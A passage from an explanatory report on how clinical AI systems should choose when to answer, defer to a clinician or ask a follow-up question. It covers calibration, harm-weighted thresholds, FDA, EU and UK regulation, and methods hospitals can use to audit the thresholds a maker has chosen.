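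Wu and colleagues succeeded by training the model to state its confidence, s, and letting ordinary software decide whether to answer. They averaged the penalty rule over every threshold from 0 to 1, which gives a reward of 2s − s² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2sq − s², which is highest when s equals q, so exaggerating confidence lowers it. On hard mathematics problems, abstaining at each threshold improved the model's ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a log scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5, a far larger model.

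Hospital staff can change an outside threshold without retraining anything, and raising it can never lead to more answers. But it still depends on calibration. Moon asked one model whether its own answers were true and used the probability it gave to "yes". At a threshold of 0.75, the raw probabilities led to a score of −0.89 per question. Correcting them with 100 labelled questions raised the score to −0.04, and using 200 raised it to just above zero.

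The correction doesn't always transfer to other kinds of questions. In 12 model versions that Moon calibrated on general trivia and tested on questions about obscure facts, the outside threshold did worse on average than always abstaining. A hospital should therefore calibrate on questions its own patients ask, and calibrate separately for topics such as drug interactions and rashes if the same confidence score corresponds to a different chance of being right in each.

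### Grading harm in free text

Calibration requires labels, and written replies are harder to label than mammograms. Kalai and colleagues deliberately use a simple division into right, wrong and abstaining, and acknowledge that assessing different harms is difficult. Even recognising an abstention can be hard. In Moon's experiments, the grading model counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those did not state the abstention in their first sentence. A reply that calls ibuprofen safe and ends with "check with your doctor" is an answer rather than an abstention, because many patients will stop reading at "safe".

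A workable approach is for clinicians to grade each reply by what a reasonable patient would do after reading it. They would need to count omissions, such as a missing warning about blood thinners, as well as false statements. A few levels of harm are probably enough, with weights from the methods used earlier to put numbers on B and H. In this invented comparison, a mild error costs 1 and a serious one costs 100:

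| Per 1,000 replies | Right | Mild errors | Serious errors | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 950 | 50 | 0 | 900 |
| System B | 980 | 10 | 10 | −30 |

System B is more accurate but has a much worse score. That score is also very uncertain, because it depends almost entirely on ten serious errors. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 5 to 18 serious errors per thousand, which puts the score between roughly +470 and −830. It therefore makes sense to oversample the questions where serious errors are most likely, then weight the results back to the normal mix.

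Thresholds can then depend on the content of the reply. If the penalty is 49 for wrongly calling a drug safe and 1 for wrongly advising against it, the scoring rule gives a confidence threshold of 98% for reassurance and 50% for caution. The chatbot could therefore advise a patient against ibuprofen on much weaker evidence than it would need to call the drug safe.

Some parts of a reply can also be more reliable than others. Wu and colleagues trained their model to give a confidence for each step, so that software can show the whole answer and highlight the doubtful parts. They chose not to delete the doubtful steps because the rest often makes no sense without them. Highlighting may not be enough for patients, since Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard low-confidence warnings. If the doubtful part is a dose, leaving it out and saying that it was left out seems safer.

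### When to ask instead

Clinicians who are unsure often ask another question. The annotators in the study by Machcha and colleagues counted requests for more information as abstention, so some of the 38 cases probably needed one more fact rather than a second opinion.

For simplicity, the example of the patient with back pain now uses a single penalty of 9 for any wrong answer. The clinician is right 95% of the time, and deferring subtracts 0.1 from the score. The chatbot assigns an 80% probability to ibuprofen being safe. Its expected score is −1.0 if it answers and 0.4 if it defers, so without more information it should defer.

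Suppose the chatbot asks whether the patient takes blood thinners. Four patients in five say no, which raises its confidence that ibuprofen is safe to 98%. It then answers and scores 0.8. One in five says yes, which puts its confidence that ibuprofen is unsafe at 92%. That is just below the 94% threshold, so it defers and scores 0.4. The average score is 0.72, which is 0.32 more than for deferring without asking. The question is therefore worth asking if its burden is less than 0.32, about three times the burden of a deferral, and typing a one-word reply is surely less of a burden than that.

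As with the old mammograms in the section on calibration, a question is worth asking only if the reply could change the decision or would help the clinician. Questions also have drawbacks. Patients misremember their medicines, and a tenth question may make them give up. A system should ask the question with the largest expected gain first and stop when no remaining question's expected gain outweighs its drawbacks. If the patient mentions a symptom that could be an emergency, the system should send them for help before asking anything else.

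### When there is no clinician

Setting a threshold this way assumes that when the model abstains, the patient can see a clinician. Zong and colleagues open with a legal example in which you ask a friend about a filing deadline. A friend who has only watched courtroom dramas should say "I don't know," but one who has just filed a similar case might reasonably answer, especially if you can't afford a lawyer. By the same reasoning, there is a stronger case for the model to answer when a patient can't afford a doctor or lives hours from one.

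The fallback formula also applies to patients who have difficulty reaching a clinician. If the clinician is right 95% of the time but the burden of the trip equals the value of three right answers, c is 3 and the threshold is 0.95 − 3/10, or 0.65. If no clinician is available, the fallback is the patient's own judgement, so the threshold for a patient who would choose correctly 60% of the time is 0.60. When the chatbot is 80% sure, answering scores −1.0 and leaving this patient to guess scores −3.0. A chatbot using the standard threshold of 0.90 would abstain, which would improve its benchmark score but leave the patient 2 points worse off than if it had answered.

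There are reasons not to lower the threshold quite that far. A patient who is guessing may stop taking a drug at the first sign of trouble, whereas one who trusts the chatbot may keep taking it, so the same error could do more harm when it comes from the chatbot. Many patients also have better options than guessing, such as a pharmacist or a telephone advice line, and the right fallback is the best one they would actually use. The chatbot can ask the patient which options those are, since the medical question doesn't include that information.

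Lower thresholds for people without doctors would give them less reliable answers than everyone else gets, which looks unfair. A uniform threshold of 0.94 would look fairer, but it would leave them with their own guesses whenever the chatbot told them to see a doctor instead of answering. The better remedy is to give them access to a clinician, and a hospital that runs such a chatbot could use its records of unanswered questions to find where clinicians are most needed.

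## Auditing a chosen threshold

A hospital that buys a clinical AI often gets the thresholds with it and may never learn how the maker chose them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU and the UK all expect makers to weigh a device's benefits against its risks, but none asks them to derive a threshold from the harms of the two errors. A hospital therefore can't assume that an approved device's threshold reflects those harms, but it can do most of that check itself.

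### What the FDA proposed in August 2026

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance. It sets no requirements and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It covers devices that use generative AI, such as the chatbot in the ibuprofen example. The mammogram model only gives a probability, so older rules apply to it.

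The paper's two axes of risk are how independently a device acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. A device may give information, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision or act alone. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) repeats one of the paper's comparisons, in which prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An output can direct action even if it avoids words like "recommend", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), so careful wording doesn't lower the rating.

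A threshold depends on how two harms compare, so a single scale for harm isn't enough to set one. A screening AI that can miss cancers would probably be rated "severe" whether a missed cancer was 5 or 500 times as bad as an unneeded recall. The FDA comes closer to comparing both harms when it considers tools that tell patients whether to seek care. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency recognises that sending either too many or too few people to hospital can be unsafe.

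The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to approval, modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests, and its maker would then confirm its performance in realistic conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements the tests could cover, including escalating too much or too little. Another element is "calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral", under which false confidence counts as a safety failure and a device can also fail by refusing too often. An FDA advisory committee had already asked for uncertainty estimates in makers' submissions, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. A maker might have to show that its device estimates its uncertainty accurately, but it still wouldn't have to state how many needless emergency visits are as bad as one missed heart attack.

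Choosing a comparator doesn't settle this either. The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Suppose the median radiologist has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, and an AI has 92% and 95%. Among 10,000 women, 1% of whom have cancer, the AI finds five more cancers and recalls 198 more healthy women. The AI is better than the radiologist only if missing a cancer is more than about 40 times as harmful as recalling a healthy woman.

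The FDA also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, which could be a delayed appointment or no care at all, and whether to test the clinician and the AI as a team. The law firm WSGR describes both as open questions. A system that defers should be tested as part of the team, because the reviewer decides many of the cases.

### What the comments asked for

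The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The one closest to decision analysis is *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber asks for objective criteria for placing a device on each axis, and wants those criteria to count the harms of both over-escalation and under-escalation. It would also replace "competency" with tests of specific tasks, and warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead makers to design around the categories instead of the risks.

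The Chamber and the FDA seem to differ on devices for patients. The FDA is considering whether these devices are riskier because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer, while the Chamber thinks the risk depends on what happens between the output and the treatment. The threshold formulas support the Chamber's view, since having a qualified reviewer check the output before treatment changes the expected harm, but a patient using a chatbot alone has no such reviewer.

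*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This argument is good for calibration, which a hospital can't fix inside someone else's model, but weaker for thresholds, because the developer doesn't know how long the hospital's patients wait for a radiologist.

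The most disputed idea is probably accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers get clearance, strongly supports it and argues that studies done before launch capture only one version of a model. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA guidance already allows a similar trade, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that the paper doesn't discuss how makers should construct the requirements from which they derive their pass marks. This is the paper's main omission on thresholds, and Lenz argues that the question should come first.

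The trade protects patients only if someone monitors the devices, and nobody seems eager to take that on. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to track AI devices in real use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to Healthcare Dive. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of resources, 24x7 reported.

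Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence each position on the grid requires, and that formal policy could be months or years away. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that in October the agency made draft guidance on generative AI one of its top priorities for the next 12 months. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

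### Rules that already exist

In its general guidance on benefits and risks, the FDA tells reviewers to consider the harm from false positives and false negatives, and how patients see the trade-off. Makers may submit studies of patient preferences but don't have to. In 2015 the agency relied partly on such a study when it approved an obesity implant that had missed its main weight-loss target. The study, a survey, found that some patients would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss they could expect. A similar survey could supply a harm ratio for a screening AI. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the FDA also asks for accuracy at the operating point, the cut-off at which the device will run, but that accuracy doesn't show whether the cut-off suits the harms of the two kinds of error.

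EU device law requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits, and requires makers to keep collecting evidence after launch. The EU AI Act adds duties for medical AI that needs outside assessment under device law. Makers must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, and must design it so that people can oversee and override it. The testing requirement comes closest to covering abstention thresholds, but the Act lets makers choose the thresholds and doesn't require them to start from B and H. These duties don't bind makers of medical devices yet. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, and a month later it proposed leaving most of the matter to device law.

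In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces regulations from 2002 that are based on older EU directives. Since June 2025, these have included stronger duties to monitor devices after launch. British and American officials are still working on frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

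Makers in all three places commonly follow ISO 14971, a standard for managing the risks of medical devices. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Lenz compares the FDA's two axes to this standard. The maker's risk file already contains most of the information needed to set a threshold. But it lists a missed cancer and an unneeded recall in separate rows, and the maker can call both acceptable without comparing them.

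### Asking for the numbers

An audit starts with a written request to the maker for B, H, c, Se and Sp, and for the source of each.

| Value | What the auditor needs | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| B and H | A description of each error, the method used and a range | Patients, clinicians and an outcome model |
| c | Reading time, wages, waiting time and extra tests | The hospital that will do the reviews |
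| Se and Sp | Results on deferred cases, from reviewers who know the AI abstained | A study the maker didn't run |

The auditor also needs the observed rate of disease near each threshold, especially if the system gives scores instead of probabilities.

A maker without a harm ratio may have chosen its thresholds to meet a workload target, as in the German screening study. The audit can still go ahead, because the deployed thresholds imply a harm ratio.

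### Working back to the harm ratio

Let t₁ be the lower threshold and t₂ the upper one, and measure c in units of H. Rearranging the two threshold formulas gives:

harm ratio implied by the lower threshold = [c + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t₁)] / (Se × t₁)

harm ratio implied by the upper threshold = [Sp × (1 − t₂) − c] / [(1 − Se) × t₂]

Suppose a maker's system clears women below 1.5% and recalls them above 60%. With the usual radiologist and a c of 0.05, the lower threshold implies a harm ratio of 6.1 and the upper one 4.3. Both are far below the 20 in the worked example.

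The two figures should agree, since a missed cancer is equally bad whichever threshold leads to it. A different detection rate could explain a gap. If the radiologist finds 91% of cancers among women near 60%, instead of 87%, the upper threshold also implies a ratio of about 6. The auditor can ask the maker for evidence of the higher rate. If the maker has none, it probably didn't derive the thresholds from the harms.

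Some thresholds can't be justified by any harm ratio. For example, a system that acts only when it is 95% sure has thresholds of 5% and 95%. The lower threshold implies a harm ratio of 1.8, but the upper one implies a ratio slightly below zero, which is impossible. At a 95% chance of cancer, a review adds 0.05 units of harm and can prevent at most 0.0485 units of harm from needless recalls.

The next step is to ask clinicians and patients whether they would accept the implied ratio. The number 6.1 will mean little to most of them, so the auditor should describe what happens at the threshold. Of 1,000 women with a 1.5% risk, 15 have cancer. Reviewing them all would find 13 of the cancers, but would take 1,000 readings and cause about 30 unneeded recalls. The maker's system skips those reviews. Anyone who would want them done has a harm ratio above 6.1, so the hospital can tell without a further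 survey that this person would lower the threshold.

### Rerunning the net benefit

People will disagree about the harm ratio, so the auditor should recalculate net benefit across its plausible range, given earlier as 10 to 100. The table shows net benefit as net true positives per 10,000 women, using the invented population from the section on patients who differ, in which 56 of the 10,000 women have cancer.

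| Harm ratio | Maker's thresholds | Thresholds recalculated for that ratio | Radiologist reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.1 | 26.8 | −31.1 |
| 20 | 28.1 | 33.0 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 32.8 |
| 100 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 40.7 |

At a ratio of 10, the maker's thresholds are nearly as good as they could be. At 20, they lose the equivalent of five detected cancers but are still much better than having a radiologist read everything. Above about 41, the hospital would do better without the AI. The recalculated thresholds beat full review in every row, so a hospital with a high ratio should ask the maker to change the thresholds before giving up on the product.

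### Watching the system after launch

The FDA's discussion paper describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for drift in performance. A hospital can do versions of the last two without waiting for a rule.

Like the recall rate, the deferral rate gives a quick signal that something has changed. If the system normally defers 15% of cases and the programme screens 1,000 women a week, chance alone will rarely move the weekly rate outside 11.6% to 18.4%. A rate outside that range probably means that the patients, the scanners or the software have changed.

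Further tests also quickly reveal errors among the women the system recalls. With an upper threshold of 26%, at least 26% of the women recalled just above it should turn out to have cancer. If only 10% do, the system is recalling women it should defer.

Overrides, where a clinician reverses an automated decision, are harder to interpret. Doctors who often recall women the AI has cleared may have spotted a fault, or they may give missed cancers more weight than was used to set the threshold. A very low override rate isn't reassuring either, since it can mean nobody is checking the AI's decisions. The hospital should record the predicted risk for every override and later compare the outcomes.

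Missed cancers among cleared women are the hardest errors to find, because nobody examines those women again until they have symptoms or their next screen. The hospital therefore has to draw a random sample of cleared women and establish who had cancer. If none of 650 sampled women did, the miss rate is below 0.46% with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 0.46% the chance of seeing no cancers would be 0.9954^650, or about 5%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of women sampled.

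Those 650 women need full follow-up. If a radiologist only rereads their images and misses 13% of cancers, the audit needs about 750 women to give the same assurance. The hospital should mix these images with the deferred ones, unlabelled, so that the radiologist doesn't know the AI has cleared them. With the usual weights, 750 readings and the resulting needless recalls total 60 units, as bad as three missed cancers. Any cancers found offset some of that.

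Finding one cancer in the sample doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. In the invented population, a calibrated system with the original 0.46% threshold clears 8,500 women whose average risk is 0.135%. A sample of 650 of these women would contain at least one cancer 58% of the time, so the system would fail an audit that allowed no misses more often than not. Allowing up to two misses in a sample of about 1,370 gives the same 95% assurance, and the system would pass 72% of the time. The hospital has to fix the sample size in advance, because the 95% no longer holds if it keeps adding women until the result looks good.

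### Sampling near the threshold

Checking that the average risk among cleared women is below 0.46% is a weak test, because the threshold applies to each woman and most cleared women should be far below it. Of the 8,500 cleared women, 7,000 have a predicted risk of 0.1% and 1,500 have a predicted risk of 0.3%. If the true risk in the second group were 1%, all 1,500 should go to the radiologist. Yet the average among all cleared women would be only 0.26%, so the model would pass the test even if every one of them were followed up. Clearing the 1,500 instead of reviewing them would lose about 141 units, as much harm as seven missed cancers.

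A random sample of 650 would include only about 115 of these women, with one cancer among them. Drawing all 650 from the group closest to the threshold is much better. We would then expect two cancers if the model is right, and six or seven if the true risk is 1%. Raising an alarm at five or more cancers would catch the fault about 78% of the time and give a false alarm about 5% of the time. The hospital should still sample some women with very low predictions, in case the model has missed something completely. To estimate the overall miss rate, it then has to weight each woman by the inverse of her chance of selection.

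Women just above the threshold provide more evidence without extra reading, because the radiologist already reads all their images. If women with predictions between 0.5% and 0.7% have cancer twice as often as predicted, the model probably understates the risk just below 0.46% too.

### How an audit can be fooled

A maker can gain by misstating the inputs, and which misstatement helps depends on its product. In the hypothetical comparison from the section on net benefit, deferral beat letting the AI decide alone only when c was below about 0.19, so a maker whose product defers often gains by understating c. A maker whose product raises many false alarms gains by understating H. In the same comparison, halving H raises the result for the AI deciding alone from 7.0 to 29.5.

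A maker selling savings in staff time has the opposite incentive. To reconcile the 1.5% threshold with a harm ratio of 20, it could claim that c is 0.23. If an unneeded recall is equivalent to €1,200, as before, then reviewing one mammogram is equivalent to about €280. Converting c back into money or minutes makes an inflated value easy to spot. The best protection is for the hospital to supply c itself, although a hospital short of radiologists also has reason to want a high figure.

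Thresholds can also change after approval. Suppose a manager with a backlog raises the lower threshold from 0.46% to 0.8%. This implies that either the harm ratio has fallen from 20 to about 11, or a review is now weighted at 0.11 units instead of 0.05. A long queue could justify the second change, but someone should have to state which one was intended. A threshold's meaning can also change while its value stays the same, if the maker updates the model. For generative AI, the update may come from another company that supplies the underlying model, and the FDA has asked how device makers should detect such updates.

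The FDA already lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan could let them recalibrate a model at a new site, so that a predicted risk of 0.46% again matches the observed rate, as long as they record the change, because recalibration doesn't alter the harm ratio. A change to the implied harm ratio is a change in values and should go back to whoever approved the original. The hospital needs a dated log of every threshold, model version and recalibration to tell which kind of change was made.

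Missing follow-up can make any system look safe. If 130 of the 650 sampled women move away, zero misses among the other 520 shows only that the miss rate is below 0.58%. That assumes the missing women are like the rest, but a woman who finds a lump may well go to a different hospital. Linking the sample to a cancer registry would find many of these cases. Follow-up can also be too short. If only a third of missed cancers come to light within a year, zero misses after one year is compatible with a true rate of 1.4%. An audit report should give the number of women lost to follow-up and the length of follow-up next to the miss rate.

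### Does publishing a harm ratio invite lawsuits?

A hospital's lawyers may object to writing any of this down. A woman whose cancer the AI missed could show a jury a document in which the hospital decided that finding a cancer was worth no more than 20 needless recalls. The worry is reasonable, because in experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish companies more harshly if they had explicitly weighed the cost of safety against lives.

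Every threshold implies a harm ratio, even if nobody has written it down. The woman's expert witness could calculate it in a few minutes by putting the deployed threshold into the formula above. Keeping quiet about the ratio therefore offers little protection once a case reaches court, and the hospital would have to defend a ratio it never chose. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because jurors may still forgive a hospital more readily for a ratio it never examined than for one it chose deliberately.

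This kind of calculation has a precedent in negligence law. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent when its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This is almost the same as the condition for deferring a case. Courts usually judge doctors by professional custom instead, but there is hardly any custom yet for AI thresholds, and a hospital that had documented how it derived its threshold could at least give reasons for it.

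On balance, it seems right to publish the trade-off behind a threshold, because patients can't object to one they don't know about and other hospitals can't correct it. But "a missed cancer equals 20 recalls" sounds like a price. It would be fairer, and probably safer, to publish how many cancers and needless recalls to expect among women just below the threshold, the range of harm ratios considered, and how patients took part in choosing.
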